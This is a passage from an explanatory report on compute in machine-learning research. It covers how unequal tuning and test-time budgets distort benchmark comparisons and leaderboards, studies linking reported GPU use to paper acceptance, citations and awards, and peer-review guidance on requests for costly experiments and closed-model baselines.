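| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three improved, and the LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained the tuned models with different random starting values and estimated that a gap of 1.0 was larger than chance would explain, so the LSTM's lead was probably real. They suspect that the RHN gained least because its inventors had already tuned it well, which is nearly unavoidable when a group develops its own model. The LSTM and the RHN scored about the same on the largest of the three datasets, but Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long there as the RHN's inventors had.

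Metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together, is the other standard case. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 loss functions (the quantities that training tries to reduce) and one variant on three image datasets. It gave each the same underlying network, 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final runs. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In these tests, the contrastive loss had the highest share of correct first matches on the bird photographs, at 68.1 percent. On the other two datasets, newer losses led it by about three to four points.

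Tuning was only part of the explanation. One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than competing methods did. Before any metric learning, that network found the right match for 48.7 percent of the bird images, compared with 41.1 percent for the network the other methods used. Musgrave and colleagues also found that most papers had tuned on the test data, and that many copied poor baseline results from earlier papers without rerunning them.

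Many papers report that a new optimizer, the rule that updates a model's parameters during training, trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by tuning AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing one setting, the learning rate, in a recipe that several of these papers had used made AdamW up to twice as fast, which equals the entire speedup claimed for many of the new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. Cutting training by about a tenth is still worthwhile in a large run, so the advance was real but much smaller than reported.

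*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly checked methods that train language models to reason about mathematics and found that many reported gains did not hold up well against tuned baselines.

These studies do not show how often benchmark gains are illusory. Researchers reexamine areas where they already suspect a problem, and a reassessment that confirmed every claim would attract less attention. Reassessments also disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed another new optimizer, Mars, while a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from the same year found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how much text each update used, which depended on the hardware each group had.

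### Twenty-seven private variants

Selecting the best of many trials can also distort public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

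To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of versions, but their paper reports the result as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

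Arena, the organization that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that the researchers had chosen the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. It also said that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

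The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because selecting the best version can add points through luck or through real differences in quality. When all the versions are equally good, the best of 50 scores beats the average by about 2.25 standard errors, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5. Singh and colleagues report margins of roughly ±20 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 10, and luck alone would add about 20 points to the best of 27 identical versions. The gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive, but the larger simulated gains remain because they come from versions that differ in quality.

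Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best version. That is right for someone choosing a model, but it is a weaker defense when people read the ranking as evidence of which company has better methods, since a company with 27 attempts has a large advantage over one with a single attempt. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still lets providers test several versions, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. This corrects for luck, but some companies can still make more attempts than others.

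### Compute spent on each answer

Many recent language models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model can score higher because it was allowed to write more, and each extra token takes compute. The size of the gain varies greatly between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks for agents (models that use tools over many steps). Raising the reasoning budget from low to high took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.3 to 55.9 percent of tasks passed, but GPT-5.4 only from 57.8 to 60.2 percent. GPT-5.4 did slightly better at the medium setting than at high.

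Rankings can also change with the token limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models on three sets of questions with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On grade-school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4 percent, ahead of GPT-OSS 20B with 48.6 percent, but GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with 94.9 percent. Part of this change reflects the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if the model runs out of tokens first. On competition mathematics at the highest limit, GPT-OSS led on all questions, but Qwen-3 32B led on those that all four models had finished. Both rankings are valid, but the first measures which model answers best within the limit, while the second includes only questions where the limit did not cut any model off.

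Multi-agent systems raise the same problem because they usually generate more text than a single model. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and five kinds of multi-agent system the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, the single models averaged 39.0 percent and the best multi-agent design, a debate between two agents, averaged 38.0 percent. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was best or statistically tied for best. At 100 tokens, the multi-agent designs mostly did better, but models produced almost no useful reasoning with so few tokens.

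Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. The agents' messages (M) are summaries of the full context (C), so they cannot hold more information about the right answer (Y) than the context does. This can be written I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is the information that two things share. The argument assumes a model that uses its whole context perfectly. Real models often lose track of long or noisy material, and dividing the work among agents can help in those cases.

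It was also hard to hold the budget fixed in their experiment. With a nominal 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0 percent on one set of questions when working alone and 66.0 percent with agents working in sequence. But a single call to the Gemini models visibly produced much less reasoning than requested, while several calls together produced more, so the two setups probably used different amounts of compute despite having the same nominal budget.

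Some evaluations report cost next to accuracy instead of holding cost constant. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the agents with the best accuracy for what they cost, a set called the Pareto frontier. A reader can then see, for example, that an agent leads by two points at five times the cost, but not whether that lead could be due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) examined 58,197 records from this leaderboard and found that 27 of the 35 steps along the frontiers, from one agent to the next more accurate one, were too small to distinguish from chance. Reported costs also differed from estimates based on token counts by factors of up to 11.7.

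### What a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer can find out whether a comparison was fair without rerunning anything. The table lists requests a reviewer could make about the running example, and its last column gives the approximate compute each would take, assuming that the baseline's search would also use runs a tenth of the full length.

| Request | What the answer would show | New compute |
|---|---|---|
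| Number of trials for each method, and the ranges searched | Whether the baseline had a comparable search | None |
| Expected best score against number of trials | Whether the winner depends on the tuning budget | None, if both methods had a search and the authors kept the scores |
| Tokens or cost per answer | Whether one method computed more at test time | None, if the authors kept the logs |
| A baseline tuned with 30 trials | How much of the lead came from tuning | About 400 GPU-hours |
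| The baseline trained with 576 GPU-hours | How much of the lead came from longer training | 576 GPU-hours |
| Four more runs of each method | Whether the lead exceeds the variation between runs | About 2,700 GPU-hours |

The first three requests are only for information that the authors probably have, and the answers may make the other requests unnecessary. If both methods had 30 trials, there is no need to tune the baseline again. Authors who lack the resources for the remaining experiments can also narrow the claim from "our method is better" to "our model has the best published score."

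Repeating runs is the most expensive request here. It shows how reliably a method performs, whereas tuning shows how well it can perform. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a large study of reinforcement learning, found that results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random starting values. In that field, five repetitions of an untuned baseline are therefore a poor substitute for tuning it. Repetition is also expensive for agents, even though no new model is trained. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees, so five repetitions for each of ten agents would cost about $40,000.

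### Where equal budgets mislead

Two methods can have equal budgets by one measure and unequal budgets by another. When Dodge and colleagues tested text classifiers, one trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, and one trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. Giving each method ten trials equalizes tuning effort but not compute. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two agent systems with the same allowance of model calls, and notes that they may still differ in tokens, waiting time or arithmetic. Dodge and colleagues add that a familiar method benefits from years of other people's tuning, which has shown where to search. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

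A single matched budget also favors methods that do well early. A reviewer would have preferred logistic regression at five trials but the neural network at 50. In the reinforcement-learning study, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but on continuous-control tasks the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Rankings can also change within one training run. Wen and colleagues saw the curves of different optimizers cross near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so a reader comparing them halfway through could pick the wrong one. A curve over several budgets is therefore better evidence than one matched point. If the authors have only a short search, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) offers a law for extrapolating how much more tuning would help.

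Small experiments make it easier to give each method the same compute, but their rankings may not hold for larger models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods for adjusting a language model after its main training. Rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer did not predict those at 7 billion. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, plain training on example answers did best at 1.5 billion and below, while SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did best at 7 billion. Loss functions differed by about one point. Two runs of one method at 3 billion parameters, with different random starting values, had a standard deviation of about two points, so chance may account for some of the reversals.

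Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with small models to tuning. Among their language models, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million, so small models need a longer search. Testing 4 or 16 configurations per model size did not reliably show the relation between size and loss, and an accurate estimate took 256. This requires less compute than it might seem, because one training run at a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

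They tried the approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should normalize its signals before or after each processing step. They trained at least 128 configurations of each design at each of three sizes, up to 134 million parameters. Normalizing before the step was easier to tune and performed better over the range they tested. Beyond that range, the result depends on whether both designs are assumed to have the same floor ε. If they do, normalizing before the step stays ahead, but if each has its own floor, the fitted curves eventually cross and normalizing afterward does better.

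## Are papers that used more compute more likely to be accepted or cited?

Two recent studies of thousands of papers both found that papers reporting more hardware had somewhat more citations. It is much less clear whether compute helps a paper get accepted, mainly because conferences rarely publish the papers they reject. One would expect it to help, because extra compute can raise benchmark scores and reviewers notice them.

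### How much hardware papers report

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, started from 34,828 papers accepted between 2022 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML, the Conference on Language Modeling and four language-processing conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" and kept 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, extracted the number and type of GPUs from the PDFs. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

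Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, covered fewer conferences but all topics, collecting 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. They also used a language model to extract hardware details, and tested it on 400 papers they had annotated by hand. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing entries, was 0.88 out of 1 when both the GPU model and the number of GPUs had to be right.

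Most authors do not give the type and number of GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5 percent of the papers they studied. For the type of GPU, they give 16.8 percent in one place and 24.2 percent in another. Chen and colleagues found both the GPU model and the count in 38.5 percent of papers, and the share rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025.

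Part of the gap between the two studies arises because GPT-4o mini missed some GPU counts when extracting data from the papers. Two researchers on Hao's team read the 312 survey papers and found the number of GPUs in 172, whereas GPT-4o mini had found it in 116. If the model missed the same proportion in the larger set, the true share there would be about 24 percent instead of 16.5. The rest may reflect the different conferences, years and topics. Hao and colleagues note that conferences that require authors to report compute tend to have higher reporting rates.

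Among papers that reported how much hardware they used, the median was four GPUs in both studies. Hao and colleagues found a mean of 46 because a few papers used enormous clusters. The projects described in the survey had a median of four contributors and a median length of 123 days.

The hardware has become much faster, however. Chen and colleagues define a paper's GPU capability as

capability = max over g of (n_g × p_g)

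where n_g is the number of GPUs of type g in a setup that the paper reports, and p_g is the peak speed of one such GPU in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). If a paper reports several setups, only the largest counts. The median rose from about 91 teraflops in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, which is the speed of four A100s, the most common GPU in recent papers. Newer chips and setups of three to eight GPUs account for most of the increase. Even in 2025, only 11.7 percent of papers with a GPU count reported nine or more.

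Capability is a speed, so it does not show how much compute a project used. The running example used eight GPUs for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours. A paper that used the same GPUs for one hour would have the same capability but use only 8 GPU-hours. To see whether they could measure consumption instead, Chen and colleagues read 240 papers that reported GPUs. They found some indication of it, such as running time or the number of runs, in only 92, and these indications were too varied to convert into a common unit.

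The hardware listed in a paper can also differ from what its authors used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the GPU count in the PDF with the first author's answer. The two matched for 54 papers. The author reported more GPUs than the PDF listed for 65 papers (46 percent) and fewer for 21. Some authors explained that they had run experiments that were not included in the final paper. Others had used several clusters but described only the one that ran the largest set of experiments.

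### Acceptance

Hao and colleagues write that greater GPU access "is associated with higher acceptance rates in eight conference venues," but their data cannot support that statement. An acceptance rate is the share of submitted papers that are accepted, and they had rejected papers only from ICLR, the one conference of the eight that published them.

Data on accepted papers alone cannot show how compute is related to acceptance. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and 30 percent of the accepted papers used more than eight GPUs. The table shows what this would imply about that relationship for three different pools of submissions.

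| Share of submissions with more than eight GPUs | Acceptance rate, more than eight GPUs | Acceptance rate, eight or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 50 percent | 21 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 45 percent | 17 percent | 32 percent |

The accepted papers are the same in every row. Only the rejected ones reveal whether a large cluster helped, made no difference or hurt.

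For ICLR, Hao and colleagues collected 751 rejected or withdrawn papers on foundation models. They removed 123 that also appeared at another conference in their data, leaving 628, although their main text gives 613. Nearly all came from the 2024 round, since few earlier papers matched the search terms. On average, the rejected papers used fewer GPUs, with less total computing speed, and had smaller author teams than the accepted ones. But Hao and colleagues call the distributions for the two groups "very similar" and caution that the sample is too small to generalize to other conferences.

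A difference in averages means little with data like these. If about one in six rejected papers reports a GPU count, as in the whole study, the average for that group is based on about 100 papers. The standard deviation among accepted papers was 933 GPUs, which would give an average over 100 papers a standard error of 933/√100, or about 93 GPUs, twice the mean of 46. One paper that used a very large cluster could change which group has the higher average, so the similarity of the distributions is the more reliable finding.

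The 123 removed papers, about one in six of those rejected by ICLR, were accepted at another conference in the data. Unless their experiments became much larger between submissions, compute cannot explain the different decisions. Removing these papers may also have exaggerated the difference between accepted and rejected papers, because it took the strongest papers out of the rejected group.

Peer review can also increase the compute a paper reports. Reviewers ask for more experiments, and the final version of an accepted paper usually includes them. Authors who withdraw after poor reviews have less reason to run them. Accepted papers could therefore report more compute than withdrawn ones even if all submissions initially used the same amount.

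Chen and colleagues had no rejected papers in their data, but they did have papers from two tiers of the ACL conferences, which allows a rough comparison. The second tier, called Findings, is for solid papers that do not make the main program, and they added 9,917 of these to check their citation results. The median Findings paper reported two GPUs and 360 teraflops, compared with four GPUs and 455 teraflops in the main program. This difference is consistent with hardware helping papers reach the main program, but the medians don't account for topic, year or institution, any of which could also produce it.

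CVPR has better data for this question. It required every 2026 submission to include a form describing the authors' hardware, so its data also cover rejected papers. The CVPR program committee released a compute report on October 28, 2026.

A correlation across all submissions would avoid the main weakness of Hao's comparison, and it would not depend on which authors chose to disclose their hardware. If papers with more GPUs did better, the reason would still be unclear. The form required only hardware information, and the section on compute costs and performance was optional, so a group that barely used its large cluster would count as a heavy user.

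### Citations

The evidence on citations is better because every accepted paper has a citation count. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations.

Chen and colleagues read the gap between these two ranges as a sign that hardware and influence are only loosely connected. But few people would expect citations to be proportional to hardware, since a paper with 1,000 GPUs would then need 250 times as many citations as a paper with four. A better reference point is the 20 percent of citations that the top fifth would have received if hardware made no difference. The top fifth exceeded that share, with about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations per paper as the rest.

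Chen and colleagues also found that 14.5 percent of papers in the top fifth by hardware capability were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. They repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of cutoffs, and the first rate was always between 1.5 and 2.1 times the second.

Papers with more hardware may also differ in other ways, such as their topic. Chen and colleagues accounted for this with regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others constant. Their main outcome was a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year. A paper at 70 has more citations than about 70 percent of those papers. They controlled for the conference and year, the topic (one of 29), the number of authors and the number of organizations. They included 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023,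 because newer papers have had too little time to collect citations.

A tenfold increase in computing capability, such as going from four A100s to 40, was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding computing capability to the statistical model raised its R² by 0.0042.

R² measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for:

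R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the percentile of paper i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and ȳ is the average over all papers. R² is 0 if the model does no better than predicting the average every time, and 1 if every prediction is exact. An increase of 0.0042 means that reported hardware accounts for an additional 0.4 percent of the variation in citation percentiles. In a slightly smaller sample of 2,077 papers, the controls alone reached an R² of only 0.09, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

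R² depends partly on how much hardware varies and how much citations vary for other reasons, so a small increase in R² does not prove that hardware makes little difference to a given paper. Citation percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29 points. Multiplying this by √0.0042 gives 1.9 points, the gap in citation percentile associated with one standard deviation of hardware capability among papers with similar controls. At 3.5 points per factor of ten, that standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in hardware. A paper with three or four times the hardware of a comparable one therefore tends to rank about two places higher out of 100, so knowing the hardware helps very little in guessing which of two papers has more citations.

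The result depends on the citation measure. The table gives the estimates for a tenfold increase in capability. The second row uses the percentile from OpenAlex, the open database that supplied the citation counts. OpenAlex sorts papers into fields by its own scheme.

| Outcome | Difference for ten times the capability | 95 percent interval | Added R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile within topic and year | 3.5 points | 1.3 to 5.8 | 0.0042 |
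| OpenAlex percentile | 1.3 points | −0.5 to 3.0 | 0.0009 |
| Citations on a logarithmic scale | 19 percent | 8 to 31 | 0.0052 |
| Expected number of citations | 61 percent | 36 to 90 | Not defined |
| Chance of being in the most cited tenth | 3.8 points | 1.1 to 6.5 | 0.0043 |

The estimate for the expected number of citations is by far the largest, most likely because a few papers receive a very large share of all citations. In Hao's data, the average paper had 40 citations and the median paper only eight. A percentile treats the step from 98 to 99 like the step from 50 to 51, although the first may be a difference of hundreds of citations. The logarithm also compresses large counts, whereas the model for the expected number gives them full weight. The pattern is consistent with hardware doing little for an ordinary paper but more for the chance of a very prominent one. Ten times the capability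 raised the chance of reaching the most cited 5 percent by 4 percentage points, a large increase on a base rate of 5 percent.

Chen and colleagues' title is accurate that more resources "do not ensure" higher impact, but their results don't support the claim that resources hardly matter. The OpenAlex estimate is uncertain, which is a reason not to overstate the relationship either. It was 3.5 points with one reasonable way of ranking papers against their field and 1.3 points with another, and the second figure is compatible with no relationship.

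They also separated the number of GPUs from the age of the chips. Ten times as many GPUs of the same generation was associated with 4.6 more percentile points, while using chips of the A100's generation or newer was associated with 4.2 more when the number of GPUs was the same. The relationship with the number of GPUs was more consistent across the other citation measures than the relationship with chip generation. The results also held for Findings papers, where ten times the capability was associated with 4.6 more percentile points, not clearly different from the 3.5 in the main program.

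Hao and colleagues also compared hardware with citations, mostly by institution. Citations per paper correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. They found highly cited papers from institutions with little compute, and concluded that more GPUs do not "inherently lead to higher research impact."

### Awards

Awards, which a committee chooses, are a third measure of success. In Chen's data, the top fifth of papers by capability received 20 to 33 percent of the awards, depending on the year. Papers with ten times the capability were 0.9 percentage points more likely to win an award, though this estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

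The association with awards was clearer for the number of GPUs. Papers that used ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award (interval 1.2 to 2.4), estimated with a method suited to rare events. Only 111 of the 5,357 papers in this analysis, about 2 percent, won an award, so 1.7 times the odds means a chance of about 3.5 percent. Newer chips made no measurable difference. It is hard to see why committees would reward the number of GPUs but not their speed, unless the number reflects something else, such as the project's size or ambition.

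*CVPR 开幕式* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), reports that the best paper at CVPR 2026 came from Google DeepMind, University College London and Oxford, and that teams from Nvidia, Meta and a group that included Microsoft Research won three of the other four paper awards. The remaining award, an honorable mention for best student paper, went to a group led by undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology, who worked on old Titan graphics cards. Their method edits images in one step without any training. A paper can therefore win an award without a large cluster. The success of the company teams doesn't show that a large cluster is enough, because these companies also employ many strong researchers.

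### Why the correlation may not be an effect

Papers that used more hardware usually differ in several other ways that could earn them citations. In Chen's data, papers with an industry author reported 85 percent more capability than other papers with the same year, conference and topic. Such papers may gain readers from a company's name or publicity, however much compute they used. The bias that Tran and colleagues found at ICLR suggests that institutions can matter in review too.

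Compute use also varies by topic. Papers on language-model agents and on models that write code reported the most hardware, and papers on syntax and sentiment analysis reported much less. If readers are also more interested in agents than in syntax, hardware and citations will rise together without either causing the other. Chen and colleagues controlled for topic, but they used only one topic label per paper, so a paper on a fashionable question can have the same label as one on a neglected question.

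Success can also lead to compute, because researchers whose earlier papers were influential find it easier to get grants, industry partners and access to a cluster. They also find more readers for their next paper. Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding controls for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the visibility of their institutions and the kind of collaboration. In the 2,077 papers with complete data, the estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points per tenfold increase. The added controls raised R² by about 0.04, and hardware raised it by a further 0.002. Information about the authors therefore predicted a paper's citations much better than the reported hardware did, although neither predicted them well.

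Controlling for topic can also remove part of the effect of compute. A group with a large cluster can choose topics that are closed to other groups, and some of those topics attract many citations. The estimate of 3.5 points comes from comparing papers on the same topic, so it leaves out this possible benefit, and the full advantage of having a cluster could be larger.

Limiting the analysis to accepted papers can also hide an effect. Suppose a conference receives 400 submissions, 100 for each combination of a good or weak idea with a large or small compute budget. It accepts every paper with a good idea, a large budget or both. Good ideas earn 20 citations and weak ones 10, whatever the budget. All 200 papers with large budgets are accepted, and they average 15 citations. Only half of the papers with small budgets are accepted, but these all have good ideas and average 20. A large budget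 doubles the chance of acceptance, yet among accepted papers it seems to reduce citations. Real conferences don't follow such a strict rule, but if reviewers give any credit for large experiments, the same selection makes the link between compute and citations look weaker than it is.

The crude measure of hardware probably has a similar effect. If hardware capability differs from the compute used by a random factor, the estimated slope shrinks toward zero. If half the variation in measured capability were such noise, the true slope would be twice as steep as the estimate. But the error may not be random, and nobody knows which kinds of authors leave out the most.

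Finally, the studies cover only papers that disclose their hardware. Chen and colleagues checked whether certain organizations disclose more often than others, and found that industry participation, collaboration and the number of organizations added almost nothing to a prediction of disclosure based on year, conference and topic. Disclosure could still depend on compute itself, because researchers may be more willing to report a large cluster than a small one. A growing number of papers also send all their queries to a commercial model over the internet, so they may depend on a great deal of compute without having any GPU to report.

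### How to measure the effect

Awarding compute by lottery would separate its effect from that of other factors, such as reputation, topic and quality of ideas. Suppose a research funder or cloud company offers grants of 10,000 GPU-hours, receives more qualified project proposals than it can supply, and draws the winners at random. Winners and losers would then be alike on average in those other factors, so any later difference in acceptances or citations beyond chance would come from the grant.

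The researchers would have to follow every applicant, including winners who never used their GPU-hours and losers who found compute elsewhere. Dropping either group would undo the randomization. They should count accepted papers per applicant as well as the acceptance rate of submitted papers, because a grant may let a project reach submission that otherwise would not. Winners and losers would all report the GPU-hours they used, including failed runs.

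Suppose 30 percent of the projects that won a compute-grant lottery and 25 percent of those that lost led to an accepted paper, and the winners used four times as much compute. If the grant helped only by providing compute, quadrupling compute raised the chance of acceptance by about 5 percentage points. A study would need about 1,250 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, or about 330 in each group to detect a difference of 10 points. Most compute-grant programs fund too few projects for the larger study, so several funders would have to pool their lotteries or use review scores, which carry more information than an accept-or-reject decision.

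Funders that refuse to draw lots could use their existing rankings. If a program gives compute to every proposal that scores at least 80 out of 100, the projects that scored 79 and 80 are probably almost equally good, so comparing projects just above the cutoff with those just below it gives an estimate similar to a lottery's. This method uses only a small share of the applicants and gives little information about projects far from the cutoff.

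Both designs measure the whole effect of compute, including better results, more experiments and more ambitious projects, so they do not show whether reviewers favor large-scale work for its own sake. To test that, conference organizers could again show two groups of reviewers different versions of one manuscript, this time changing only the reported hardware, for example from 8 GPUs to 512.

The compute forms that CVPR collects allow a study that is easier to run than an experiment. Analysts could compare accepted and rejected submissions from the same research group in the same year, which removes differences between groups in reputation and access to hardware. To compare the compute used, they would need GPU-hours for every submission, not only a description of the machines. The comparison would still be biased, because a group tends to give the most GPUs to the project it considers most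 promising.

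## When may a reviewer ask for a larger experiment?

Reviewers sometimes request experiments that authors cannot afford. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people in natural-language processing, recruited through the ACL's mailing list and Twitter. In the previous three years, 30.1 percent had received a request for experiments too expensive for their budget, 52.6 percent had not, and the rest were unsure. Seventy-seven people had received more than one such request.

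Lee and colleagues then asked those who had received a request whether the criticism was justified, meaning that the original, smaller experiments were not enough to support the paper's main claims. Of those who answered, 65.9 percent said no. The true share of unjustified requests is probably lower, because authors are not neutral judges of their own papers. Only about 94 people had received a request, so the 65.9 percent figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

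A larger majority, 83.7 percent of all respondents, wanted reviewers to explain what evidence a paper lacks and how the extra experiment would supply it. Most of them had not received an expensive request themselves. Forty-one percent wanted authors to justify how they spend their budgets.

Lee and colleagues do not call their sample representative. It was self-selected, and people who had received an unreasonable request had more reason to answer. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how often reviewers ask for runs on today's much larger models.

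A newer survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025), received 2,385 complete responses from people involved in ICLR 2025. About 33 percent agreed that publishing reviews forces authors to run unnecessary extra experiments, and about 29 percent disagreed. The question was about the effect of openness rather than the cost of the experiments, so the answers do not update the 30.1 percent. Demands for extra experiments were the most common unsupported complaint in the ARR reviews from 2022.

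### What the claim requires

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) addresses such requests in H13 on its list of heuristics. Reviewers can always think of another experiment, but a paper needs only "sufficient evidence for the claim that the authors are making." Reviewers may suggest experiments beyond that but should not reject a paper for lacking them. A reviewer who believes the claim depends on a specific extra comparison has to explain why in the review. ARR considers demands for unnecessary experiments especially damaging to short papers, which have four pages and may present only a proof of concept or a negative result.

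Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, apply the same test to compute. They want reviewers who ask for extra compute, or a larger or paid model, to show that it is "necessary to evaluate the claim rather than merely preferable." Otherwise, reviewers should suggest improvements the authors can make with the resources they have.

Since the test compares evidence with a claim, authors can pass it either by running the experiment or by weakening the claim until the existing evidence supports it. Weakening the claim takes no compute, so a reviewer who asks for a compute-intensive run should usually offer that option as well.

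The test is harder to apply when a paper states its claim more strongly in some places than in others. The authors may claim better language models in the title but report in the limitations section that they tested only one model. The reviewer and the authors can then disagree about whether a larger experiment is needed because they have different claims in mind. A reviewer can prevent this by quoting the sentence that lacks support and describing the result that would support it.

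A paper that weakens its claim to satisfy H13 can still lose points for lack of scale. H13 applies to soundness, but ARR scores excitement separately, and a reviewer may honestly find a result about one small model less exciting than a result about many. That is a fair judgment of importance, as long as the reviewer does not present it as a flaw in the evidence.

ARR also tries to stop reviewers from asking for one experiment after another. Reviewers who see a paper again after revision should not raise new issues unless the revision itself created them. In the first review, they should say how much difference each requested improvement would make, because an experiment wastes the authors' compute if no result could change the reviewer's mind.

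### Closed models as baselines

Reviewers who ask for a larger experiment often want the method compared with the best commercial language model. Such a model is closed if people can use it only through its maker's website or paid interface. Under H14, a reviewer may ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making." ARR's reasons are that a closed model may have been trained on the test questions and that too little is known about closed models in general.

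Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, proposed a stricter rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." Under this rule, a model is open if people can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its versions and training data are documented. It is reasonably reproducible if its makers have published enough for someone with the necessary compute to rebuild it.

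Rogers says that researchers who claim a new method improves on the state of the art must establish that the rival system does not already use the same idea, that the gain comes from their idea and not from a difference in model size, training data, tuning or luck, and that neither system has seen the test data. They can establish none of this when the rival is a closed model. Rogers accepts that a closed model's score shows what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve, and that it can serve as an upper bound, but argues that it cannot serve as a point of comparison.

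This rule does little to reduce the compute that reviewers can demand. Rogers counts BLOOM, an open model with up to 176 billion parameters, as reasonably reproducible, even though reproducing it would take a supercomputer. Testing a closed model takes no GPUs, only a fee for each query. A comparison with a closed model may therefore be cheaper to run but provide weaker evidence.

The practical objection to Rogers's rule is that readers use closed models and want to know how a new method compares with them. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers from the ACL's archive and found that 47.8 percent of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If a new method answers 70 percent of questions and a commercial system answers 95 percent, authors have a good reason to report the commercial system's score as context, but reviewers don't have a reason to reject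 a paper about something else for leaving it out.

A reviewer who insists on a closed baseline may also be asking for a result that nobody can check a few years later. Among the papers that used a closed model, 71.6 percent used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated, meaning that the provider had announced its retirement. In 34.3 percent of these papers, at least one of the closed models had been shut down by June 2026. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

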